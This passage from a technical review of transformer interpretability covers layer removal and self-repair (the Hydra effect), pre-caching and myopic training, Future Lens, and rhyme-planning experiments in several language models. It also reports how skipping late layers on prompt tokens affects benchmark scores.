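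When a correct answer is no longer a model's top prediction, it may still rank near the top. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of pruning, which deletes individual weights but keeps all the layers. They looked at questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly both in writing and by multiple choice. For 12% of these questions in English and 39% in Swahili, the pruned model could still pick the right option but could no longer write the answer. In such cases, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5. Some of these errors are minor. For example, when asked when the Azores were discovered, the complete model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century", which is less exact but not false.

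Long answers also give small errors more chances to matter. If each token in a 200-token solution has an independent 0.1% chance of spoiling it, 82% of solutions succeed. At 1% per token, only 13% do. The same change would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point on a test that needs a single token. Answer length cannot be the only reason reasoning suffers, given the failures on one-token arithmetic. Gromov and colleagues also found that MMLU accuracy held up when the model wrote out its reasoning first. That is weak evidence, though, because writing out the reasoning lowered even the complete model's accuracy from about 69% to 43%.

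### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied how the remaining layers of a 32-layer Chinchilla model react when one is missing, which test scores don't show. For each factual prompt, they first measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token. They then replaced one layer's output and measured the direct effects of all the later layers again, averaging over 15 replacements.

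McGrath and colleagues found that for most prompts and layers, a layer's direct effect was larger than its total effect, and that in most layers the two were only weakly correlated. Later layers were making up for much of the loss when a layer was removed. Without this compensation, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution to the score and may also damage later layers that depend on it.

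In one example, researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18. The direct effect of attention layer 20 then grew substantially, while those of the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

In the normal run, many late MLP layers lower the score of the leading token, which is another way late layers regulate confidence. When an attention layer that promoted this token was missing, these MLP layers compensated by lowering the score less.

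Together, these reactions restored about 70% of the lost score when the missing layer was in the middle of the network. For attention layer 23, the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts. Nearly all of the compensation at that depth came from MLP layers that reduced the token's score by less than usual. Other attention layers contributed more of the compensation for earlier layers, so the image of new heads fits those layers better.

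A layer with a large direct effect can have a small total effect. Suppose a model has to choose between "baseball" and "football", and its score is the logit of "baseball" minus that of "football". The score starts at 1, and layer 1 adds 4. Layer 2 adds half the difference between the current score and 7. Layer 3, an MLP, subtracts half of any excess over 2.

| | Normal run | Without layer 1 | Difference |
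|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 1 (attention) | +4 | none | −4 |
| Layer 2 (attention) | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| Layer 3 (MLP) | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Final score | 4 | 3 | −1 |

Layer 1 has a direct effect of 4 and a total effect of 1. Removing it only lowers the probability of "baseball" from 0.98 to 0.95, because the later layers compensate. If they had not reacted, the final score would have fallen to 0 and the probability to 0.5. The logit lens suggests that layer 1 contributes most to the prediction, which is true of the normal run, whereas the removal test suggests that the layer hardly matters.

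Removing layer 1 alone lowers the final score by 1, and removing layer 2 alone lowers it by 0.5, but removing both lowers it by 3, twice the sum of the separate losses. Tests on single layers can therefore make a block look safer to delete than it is. This kind of compensation may also contribute to the sudden collapse on MMLU, since a model could keep its score until a deletion also removes the compensating layers.

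It is unclear why a trained model compensates for damage that it never suffers in normal use. Earlier researchers suspected dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it. They conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor models that can compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, suggest iterative inference as an explanation. If a later layer corrects whatever error remains, it automatically does more when an earlier layer has done less, as layer 2 does in the example.

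### Repair by normalisation

Rushing and Nanda tested whether compensation also occurs on ordinary text and for smaller parts of the network. They replaced the outputs of single attention heads and defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, including heads in the last layer of Pythia 1B. That model runs attention and MLP in parallel within each layer, so no attention or MLP layer comes after these heads.

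What remains after them is the final normalisation. Let S be its scale factor in the normal run and S′ the factor without the head. If all other components are held fixed, the correct token's logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Removing a head usually shortens the state, so S/S′ is above 1 and the rest of the logit grows. With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21. A 2% change in scale thus hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured.

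This kind of repair is weak evidence of how well the model still predicts after the removal, because normalisation also enlarges the logits of competing tokens. In the example, a rival token with a logit of 14 would also gain 0.28, so the correct token's lead over it would still shrink by almost the full 0.5. McGrath and colleagues avoid this problem by using a fixed scale factor.

Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, later components overcompensated, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. On others, later components performed worse without the head, which lowered the logit further. An average such as 70% therefore doesn't predict what happens on a particular prompt.

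Layers also counteract each other when none have been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the additions of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, the cosine similarity between neighbouring additions averaged about −0.2, with most of the opposition in the first two-thirds of the network. If both additions have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other in this way, and GPT-2 and Phi didn't show the pattern. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

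Patrawala and colleagues also report that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the preceding layer's addition. If so, removing a layer should also remove most of the correction that follows it, and the state should change by less than the removed layer's addition. But the correction and the addition are opposed as directions in the state, and this opposition may not affect any token's score.

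### Hidden roles and exaggerated damage

Compensation can make a layer that matters look idle if idle means that removing the layer doesn't change the output. If later layers fully restored the output, the removed layer would count as idle even though it helps produce the output in every normal run. Its backup would count as idle too if it affects the output only when the first layer is missing, but removing both would change the output.

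Removal can also make a layer look more important than it is. Suppose again that there are two tokens, A and B, whose logit difference is the first coordinate of the state. The state starts at (3, 0). Layer 1 adds (0, 10) for every text, so its addition contains no information about the text. Layer 2 adds the second coordinate minus 10 to the first. In the normal run this changes nothing, and A has a probability of 0.95. Without layer 1, layer 2 subtracts 10 from the first coordinate, and the probability of A falls below 0.001. Changing the constant in layer 2 from 10 to 0 would restore the original prediction.

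Gromov and colleagues found evidence of such exaggeration in Llama 2 70B. Besides choosing layers by angle, they tried deleting the deepest layers except the last. Before repair training, accuracy on exam questions fell quickly towards chance, and the loss on ordinary text rose rapidly even after small deletions. After repair training, the model did about as well as when they had chosen the layers by angle. The model is unlikely to have relearned the exam material from a few hundred million tokens of web text, so the remaining layers probably still contained that knowledge. Most of the initial damage must then have come from giving the last layer states unlike any it had received in training.

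A successful repair shows that the remaining layers can learn to manage without the deleted ones. They may do so by taking over the deleted layers' work, so the repair doesn't prove that those layers did nothing. The incomplete recovery on mathematics is more informative about the original model, because a mismatch between layers alone should have been relatively easy to repair.

The result also depends on what researchers substitute for a removed output. In the example with the constant addition, skipping layer 1 ruins the prediction, while replacing its addition with the average over many texts does no harm. Using a layer's output from another text avoids some unnatural states but can introduce false information. If researchers replace a layer's output on a prompt about a baseball player with its output on a prompt about a footballer, the model loses support for "baseball" and may gain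 support for "football". McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacements partly because the effects of individual ones varied so much.

For one head in Pythia 160M, Rushing and Nanda compared replacing the head's output with zeros and replacing it with output from other text, on the tokens where the head had the greatest direct effect. Zeros shortened the final state on all of these tokens, and output from other text shortened it on 91% of them. For another head, in the model's last layer, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been promoting that token.

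Compensation and added damage can also cancel out in the same test. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the correct logit by exactly 0.5, later layers may not have reacted, or some may have restored 0.3 while others, disturbed by the unfamiliar state, took away another 0.3. To tell these cases apart, we have to measure each later layer's direct effect before and after the removal.

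## Computation at one position that serves later positions

A layer can leave the prediction at its own position unchanged and still do something the model needs a few words later. Suppose a text begins "Michael Jordan". The next word might be "was", "and" or "scored", and knowing that Jordan played basketball is little help in choosing between them. If the text continues "played the sport of", that fact is exactly what the model needs. It could recall the fact at "Jordan" and keep it in the residual stream there until an attention head fetches it at "of". The logit lens and the tuned lens, which decode only a next-token prediction, need not show the recall. (The Jacobian lens also takes account of a state's effect on later outputs.)

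Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a similar example. A model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is", and deleting that representation would then keep it from writing "Austin" after "is". How much a finding of this kind proves depends on the experiment:

| Claim about "basketball" at "Jordan" | Experiment | What remains open |
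|---|---|---|
| A decoder can find it there | Train a decoder to predict later words from the state at "Jordan" | Whether the model ever uses it |
| The model uses it later | Change the state at "Jordan" and see whether the later answer changes | Whether it also helps the prediction at "Jordan" |
| Training put it there for later use | Train another model in which later errors cannot shape earlier states | Whether the original model needs it for this text |

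### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Training lowers the sum of the losses at all positions, where the loss at a position is the surprisal of the token that really comes next. What the model computes at position i affects the loss there and, through attention, at every later position j. The gradient that adjusts the computation at position i is therefore

∇_i ℓ_i + Σ ∇_i ℓ_j, with j later than i

where ℓ_j is the loss at position j, and ∇_i is the gradient with respect to the weights as the model uses them at position i. (The weights are the same everywhere, so training adds these gradients up over all positions.) The first term rewards a better prediction of the next token. The sum rewards anything that later positions can use.

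In the modified two-coordinate example, layer 2 subtracts the *previous* position's second coordinate. Let c be the number that layer 1 writes into the second coordinate. Changing c does not affect the prediction or the loss at the position where layer 1 writes it, so training changes c only because of its effect on the loss at the next position. The logit difference there is 0.5 − c, and if B is the right answer, the loss is ln(1 + e^(0.5 − c)). The slope of this loss at c = 0 is −0.62, so training increases c.

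*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a state might contain information that helps later predictions. Under pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the current prediction. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that most help the current prediction are also the ones that most help later ones, so the model computes useful information for later positions without any pressure to do so. For example, recalling basketball at "Jordan" could be a breadcrumb if it makes "scored" more likely as the next word and "sang" less likely.

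The difference matters for layers that appear to do nothing. A breadcrumb should affect the current prediction, at least after later layers process it, so removing the layer that wrote it should change that prediction. Removing a layer that wrote a pre-cached feature may leave the current prediction unchanged.

### Training without rewards from later positions

To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained models with the sum in the gradient removed, which they call myopic training. A myopic model still reads earlier positions through attention, but training treats the states there as fixed. Its attention weights can learn to use whatever those states contain, but training does not adjust the states to reduce errors at later positions. The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one, and it is small if breadcrumbs are enough.

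They first built a task that makes pre-caching valuable. At each position n the model receives a random number x_n and a signal for which of two answers to give:

- with probability 1 − p, the answer is x_n itself
- with probability p, it is sin(10x_(n−1)) + sin(10x_(n−2)) + … + sin(10x_(n−10))

The sine of the current number is not part of the current answer, but a two-layer transformer can do well by computing it in layer 1 at every position. Layer 2 then only has to collect the sines from ten earlier positions and add them. If layer 1 doesn't compute the sines, layer 2 must compute a complicated function of ten numbers in one step, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

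The table gives the losses divided by p. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

| p | Chance that no later answer needs a given sine | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The myopic models did barely better than always giving the same constant answer. In the ordinary models, a linear decoder could recover the current number's sine after layer 1, but the sines of the previous ten numbers only after layer 2, as the first strategy requires. The decoder could not have computed the sine itself, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear correlation. The model learned to compute the sines even when nine out of ten would never be needed. So transformers can learn to pre-cache, at least on a task designed around it.

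### Ordinary text and larger models

On real text the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading an ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions improves the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, or 94% as much. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models pass on to later positions. The remaining difference of 0.12 is not trivial, since it raises perplexity from about 27 to 30 if the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual. By comparison, going from 12 layers to 32 improved the loss of Muhtar and colleagues' models by only about 0.02, although on different data. The myopic GPT-2 did better than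 the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where there is little to read from earlier positions, but soon fell behind.

A small gap would not prove that an ordinary model does no pre-caching, because the model might lose some accuracy on the current prediction and gain slightly more on later ones. To measure that lost accuracy, the third model in the table is trained only to predict the next token, while a frozen ordinary model supplies all the earlier states. Its loss is 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so GPT-2 gives up very little current accuracy to help later positions. It could still do a lot of computation for them, because a layer with spare capacity could do this work with almost no effect on the current prediction. A lens would make that layer look idle.

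Wu and colleagues tested the effect of scale on eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They took the released models and trained them further on 10 million passages, either ordinarily or myopically. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap in loss between the two versions grew with size, and they call pre-caching non-negligible in the largest model. The myopic versions began with whatever pre-cached features the original training had produced and may have kept some, which would make the gap too small. But larger models may need longer to adapt to a new training rule, which would exaggerate the growth. The direction of the trend is believable, but its size is uncertain. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not measure any benefit that comes hundreds of words later.

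### A third source of features that look useless

Blocking the gradient from later losses does not remove every feature that is irrelevant to the next token. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) describe another source of these features, which they call circuit sharing. The model applies the same weights at every position, so if it learns a feature because the feature helps at some positions, it may also compute it at positions where it doesn't help.

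They measured this in a transformer trained on the board game Othello, which predicts legal moves from the moves so far. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. For each training step, the researchers estimated how far each part of the gradient pushed the model towards its final representation of such a square. The 95% intervals were 2.9 to 9.9 for circuit sharing, 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching, and −4.7 to 2.7 for the direct reward from the next token, so the last effect could be zero. The model's knowledge of currently irrelevant squares therefore seems to come mostly from situations where those squares were relevant. In a language model, a layer may likewise compute something at one position that helps predict neither the next word nor any later one.

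Rofin and colleagues also trained two-layer models on a task that needs something like an induction head. The model had to find which tokens most often followed "A" in a random sequence, which required recording at each position whether the previous token was "A". That record doesn't help predict the random sequence, and none of the myopic models learned the task. In real text, the previous word usually helps predict the next one, so recording it helps even a myopic model. This may explain why the myopic GPT-2 lost so little.

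### How much one state reveals about later tokens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a single state predicts the tokens after the next one, using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York". In this example, the test is whether a decoder can find "York" in the state at "in", before the model has written "New".

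The simplest decoders are linear maps, trained separately for each layer and distance. One kind outputs vocabulary scores directly. The other resembles the tuned lens but predicts the last-layer state at a later position, and the model's unembedding then decodes that state.

The remaining methods use the model itself as the decoder. The researchers copy the state into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", at the same layer, and let the remaining layers run. In the learned-prompt version, they replace the words of this prompt with ten vectors that they train to bring out the later tokens. The table gives the accuracy at each method's best layer, on 1,000 test positions:

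| Method | Next token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to vocabulary | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Linear map to later state | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Learned prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

For comparison, guessing from a table of which token usually follows each token gave the right second token 20.1% of the time. With the learned prompt, accuracy on the later tokens was highest at layer 14, halfway through the network, whereas accuracy on the next token was highest at the last layer. This fits the idea that middle layers hold information for later positions and the last layers work mainly on the current prediction. At layer 14, when the state belonged to a lower-case token that begins a word, the learned prompt predicted the second token correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 20.8%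 for the linear map to a later state. For lower-case tokens that continue a word, the figures were 32.5% and 25.2%. Pal and colleagues found about the same or slightly lower accuracy on multi-token names such as "New York City", so these names do not explain the result.

The learned prompt's figures overstate what one state contains. In Pal and colleagues' test, the model also receives the original tokens up to the one it has to predict, so its input includes "New" when it predicts "York". That probably explains why the fixed prompt does better on the fourth token than on the second. Only the linear maps predict from the state alone, and their accuracy falls for tokens further ahead, as expected. The test was also easier for all methods than ordinary text would be, because the researchers kept only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly.

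On general text, information about upcoming tokens fades within a few words. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear decoders on three large models. The decoders predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from token frequencies, at any layer.

Hanna and Ameisen argue that successful decoding is not evidence of planning. If a model always writes the even numbers in order, a decoder can predict its output many tokens ahead, but the model needs no plan. Future Lens shows that GPT-J's states contain information about later tokens. Copying a state into another prompt shows that the model can use that information there, but not that it did so in the original text.

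### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

Rhyming verse can be used to test whether computation at one position serves later positions, because a rhyme depends on a word from the previous line and comes at a predictable place. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have written one word after another and chosen a rhyme only at the end, which *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls improvising.

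Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using 30 million features. Most of these features are inactive at any one time, and many represent something recognisable. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the probability of the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the newline.

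The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted other features that are active before comparisons, which helped produce "like". Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line that led up to "habit" instead. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

This is strong evidence that computation at one position serves later ones, because after the change, the model writes a whole line to fit it. It is less clear how often the model plans like this. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the features may have failed to capture the planning.

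At the newline, where the next word is "His", layers that add "rabbit" to the state could leave the decoded prediction almost unchanged.

### The same test in other models

Ma and Rui looked for a couplet's rhyme in the state at the newline after its first line, using open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Linear decoders could find it in the largest model in each family. They then replaced the state at the newline with the state from a couplet with a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line took on the new rhyme. It did so 63% of the time at the best layer of Gemma 3 27B, but almost never at any layer of Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. The Qwen and Llama models contain the rhyme at the newline but do not use it there. They use the state at the last word of the first line, and replacing that state did change the rhyme.

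The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, but the difference between the models is far larger than this uncertainty. In Gemma, information about the rhyme reaches the newline mainly through a few attention heads. Replacing any one head's output had no measurable effect, so tests on single components would have missed these heads, but replacing five together produced the new rhyme 46% of the time.

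*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls implicit planning universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters. In 23 open models, the researchers computed the average difference between the states for two rhymes and added it to the state at one position. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, which agrees with Ma and Rui. The effect at the last word is weak evidence of planning, because a model that chooses its rhyme only at the end of the next line also has to use that word.

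Their better evidence comes from the words before the rhyme in the second line. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. The model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words already made that rhyme more likely. The effect was about as strong for the new rhyme in steered lines. Subject matter may account for some of this. A vector computed from lines ending in "night" or "light" could encode their typical topics as well as their sound, and a line about stars makes "night" a likely ending even without a planned rhyme.

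Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line switched the larger models to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words these models wrote before the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach than the original words did. The models mostly seem to retrieve the rhyme near the end of the second line. The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, because Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it completed the line, which could hide a small benefit from the wording.

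Over shorter distances, Qwen3 does look ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must produce "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right, and setting its features for "accountant" to zero made "an" less likely. Information about the second word improves the prediction of the first, so even myopic training would reward computing it early. A model can therefore plan without pre-caching. It can also pre-cache without planning, since a fact stored at "Jordan" for later use need not affect any of the words in between. The rhyme experiments don't show why training placed a rhyme at Gemma's newline. Finding out would require training a myopic version of the model and checking whether the rhyme still appears there.

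The clearest negative result comes from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, gave Gemma four-line verses that stopped just before the final rhyme, and added a feature for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" rose to 0.457 when the feature was added at the last position, and stayed near 0.00000005 when it was added anywhere else. The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the Claude result, but the model predicts the rhyme word at the last position, so a change there involves no looking ahead. A correction in July 2026 reports that intervening at the newline has no effect in either model. The models' small size could explain this, but it cannot explain why Llama 3.1 70B does not use the newline when the smaller Gemma 2 9B does.

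## How deep in the network a position still serves later ones

Computation at one position can affect later positions only through attention, and attention in each layer reads the states that enter that layer. Later positions can therefore use what layer l adds at that position only in layer l + 1 and above, so what the last layer adds can affect only the prediction at its own position.

### A model with four layers and two positions

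Suppose a four-layer model reads a text with "Jordan" at position 1 and "of" at position 2. One layer adds the association with basketball at "Jordan", and a single attention head in layer 3 copies it from there to "of".

| Layer that adds "basketball" at position 1 | Layers that can read it at position 2 | Does the head in layer 3 find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 and 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | Yes |
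| 3 | 4 | No |
| 4 | None | No |

If layer 3 adds the fact, it comes too late for the head, which reads the state from before that addition. A head in layer 4 could still read it, but this model has no head there that attends to sports. The architecture limits how deep in the network a position can add information that later positions use, and the model's learned heads may lower that limit.

Layer 4's attention can still read everything that layers 1 to 3 added at position 1. A late layer can therefore depend on earlier positions even if no later position depends on what that layer adds.

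When a model generates text, its last layer can still affect later positions through the token it helps choose, which enters the first layer at the next position. The rest of the last layer's output doesn't reach later positions.

Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, built a model without this limit. Their Feedback Transformer combines the states from all layers at a position into one vector, which every layer at later positions can read. They tested it on programs of 100 statements, such as assigning 5 to x or increasing y if x is 4. In an ordinary transformer, each updated value becomes available only one layer above the old one, so a long enough chain of updates needs more layers than the model has. On programs with three variables, an ordinary four-layer transformer got 33.7% of the answers right and an eight-layer one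 47.4%, compared with 99.1% for the Feedback Transformer. The drawback is that training must process text one token at a time instead of all at once.

In an ordinary model with L layers, L − l later layers can read what layer l adds. In the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, that is 60 layers for layer 20, 40 for layer 40 and 20 for layer 60. The number falls by one with each layer, so the architecture alone would not cause a sudden drop halfway through the network.

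### Skipping a layer only up to a chosen position

Csordás and colleagues looked for such a drop. As with the depth score, they skipped one layer at positions up to a chosen one and measured what changed at later positions, both in what the layers added and in the output probabilities. The runs with and without the skipped layer received the same text, so a changed prediction could not alter the words that followed.

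In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half of the network barely changed the computation at later positions, except for some layers at the very top. It also affected later predictions much less than skipping a layer in the first half did, although late layers matter about as much as early ones to the current prediction. The researchers again recorded the largest change across the positions they measured, so even the most affected position changed little.

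The exception at the top is odd, because few layers remain there to use any information. One possible reason is that the last few layers add more to the state than earlier layers do, so skipping one disturbs it more.

Llama 3.1 8B and 405B gave the same result. In the instruction-tuned 70B model, every layer mattered somewhat more to later predictions, but the difference between the two halves of the network remained. The pattern was weaker in the Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, a single layer carries most of the information from earlier positions to later ones. As with layer 3 in the example, most of what a position adds after that layer would come too late for later positions to use.

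Hu and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 models further trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length in writing. These models reason better than the originals, but their late layers had no more effect on later positions. The researchers suggest that the improvement comes from longer written reasoning rather than deeper computation at each token. This makes sense because once a model writes down an intermediate result, every layer that helped to produce it has contributed to what follows.

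### The same test on proteins

Siji and colleagues ran this test on the 26 protein models in their seven families, using 40 protein sequences. Two families, ProGen2 and ProGen3, predict amino acids from left to right, so the test needed no changes. The other five fill in blanks and attend in both directions, so they have no "later" positions. For these, the researchers blanked out 15% of each sequence, skipped a layer at a random selection of positions, and measured the effect at the blanks outside that selection. The architectural limit still applies, because what the last layer adds at one position cannot reach any other.

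The weak effect of late layers, which most families shared, was clear in ESM2 from 150 million parameters upwards and grew stronger with size. Three results differed from those for Llama:

- All five families that fill in blanks had a region of weak effects among the early layers as well as the late ones. The researchers suspect that these early layers develop features that matter to other positions only at a later stage.
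- In ESM3, which handles protein structure as well as sequence, the early layers had the weakest effects, and the layers that mattered most to other positions' predictions were near the middle. Its states for a protein's sequence and for its structure were similar through the first 60% of the layers and then diverged, so the early layers may mainly bring the two kinds of input into a common form.
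- In ProGen3, the contrast between early and late layers did not grow with size. This model sends each token through only some of its weights, a design called mixture of experts, which may lead to better use of depth. One family is too little evidence to establish that.

Late layers therefore have little effect on other positions even in domains well beyond language, but early layers don't have a strong effect everywhere.

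### Altering everything from one layer upwards

Skipping one layer at a time could understate what the late layers do together, because the remaining layers may compensate. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, avoided this problem by altering the states of all tokens except the current one from a given layer upwards. They used three 32-layer models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B) and, for arithmetic, the mathematics model Llemma 7B, all without further training.

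The experiments altered earlier tokens' states in two main ways. Freezing passes each earlier token's state after layer k unchanged to all higher layers. Those layers then add nothing at earlier positions, but later tokens can still read what the lower layers wrote. The other method replaces the states after layer k with random vectors of the same length, which also destroys the information from the lower layers. In the four-layer example, freezing the state after layer 2 would do no harm, because the head in layer 3 reads that state. Replacing it with noise would destroy the fact before the head could read it.

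The table gives the layer from which each change did little or no harm:

| Task | Freezing | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the capitals of 194 countries | About layer 15 | About layers 20 to 25 |
| Adding and subtracting single digits | Layer 16 | Only the top 10% of layers |
| Answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) | Layer 20 in Llama 2, 25 in Yi, 30 in Mistral | Layers 25 to 27 in Llama 2, never fully in the others |
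| Summarising news articles | Layer 20 in Llama 2, top layers in Yi, never fully in Mistral | Top layers in Yi, never in the others |

The freezing results are the most direct evidence about idle layers. In most of these cases, later positions did not need what the top quarter to half of the layers would have added at earlier positions. Mistral is the clearest exception, since it needed nearly all its layers to answer questions about a paragraph.

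In arithmetic, the states at earlier positions could be frozen after layer 16, but replacing them with noise did damage until close to the top layer. Turning off attention from any layer upwards reduced arithmetic to chance level. Some of this damage may come from giving the model states that don't occur in normal use, but the most natural interpretation is that late layers still read numbers that early layers stored at those positions.

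Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also ran the kind of test that was missing for the copied word "plasma". In the question "What is the capital of Italy?", they replaced the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from another prompt, at the same layer. The models answered "Paris" when the replacement was below roughly the top third of the network and "Rome" when it was within the top third, so by then they had already copied the country's identity to other positions. This only shows when one fact is no longer needed, and other information at the same position could be needed for longer.

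### Prompts that skip the late layers

If late layers add little at earlier positions, engineers can save computation by skipping them there. Qiao, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *SwiftKV* that prompts at their company, Snowflake, are about ten times as long as the answers, so processing the prompt often takes most of the computation. Their system does not run the late layers on prompt tokens.

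The late layers still have to read the prompt when the model writes its answer. Attention reads an earlier position through two vectors, a key, which determines how much weight the position gets, and a value, which contains the information to be copied. Each layer normally computes them from the state that enters it. If c is the first layer that prompt tokens skip, the system instead computes them for every layer j from c upwards as

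keys and values of layer j = W_j Norm( h(c) )

where W_j stands for that layer's own key and value matrices. This amounts to freezing the prompt's states before layer c. The last prompt token and all the tokens that the model writes still go through every layer.

Qiao and colleagues then retrain the late layers' attention matrices, less than 10% of the model's weights, to reproduce the original model's output. The lower layers stay as they were, so training cannot have moved the missing work into them. He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, use the same shortcut without any retraining. The table gives average scores, which cover different tests for the two systems:

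| System | Model | Layers skipped for the prompt | Complete model | With skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 73.71 | 73.59 |
| | | 50% | 73.71 | 72.70 |
| | | 62.5% | 73.71 | 66.09 |
| | Qwen 2.5 14B | 25% | 77.38 | 76.23 |
| | | 50% | 77.38 | 69.93 |
| He, Fu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 70.19 | 68.47 |
| | Qwen3-VL 8B | 33% | 74.00 | 73.16 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 63.07 | 62.95 |

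Skipping half the layers lowered Llama 3.1 405B's score by 0.7 points. Qwen 2.5 14B's score fell much more, possibly because its states change more between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network.

He, Fu and colleagues chose which layers to skip by multiplying each layer's addition by a number g, normally 1, with separate numbers for the prompt and for the answer. They score a layer by

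importance = average of (∂loss/∂g)²

which, under some assumptions, is roughly proportional to how much the loss would rise if g fell to 0. In Llama 3.1 8B, the importance of the final layers was close to zero for the prompt and very high for the answer. Unlike the maxima of Csordás and colleagues, this is an average, and it points the same way.

Their comparison with ordinary layer removal shows how different the two roles are. When they used the ShortGPT rule to choose a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's layers and deleted them at all positions, its GSM8K score fell from 79.7% to 0.4%. When they skipped the last ten of the 32 layers for prompt tokens only, the score was 77.3%.

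The results also show how much depends on the task. HotpotQA asks questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the scores were:

| Layers skipped for the prompt | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| 33% | 80.2 | 63.1 |
| 40% | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| 50% | 78.5 | 34.7 |
| 60% | 38.5 | 5.5 |

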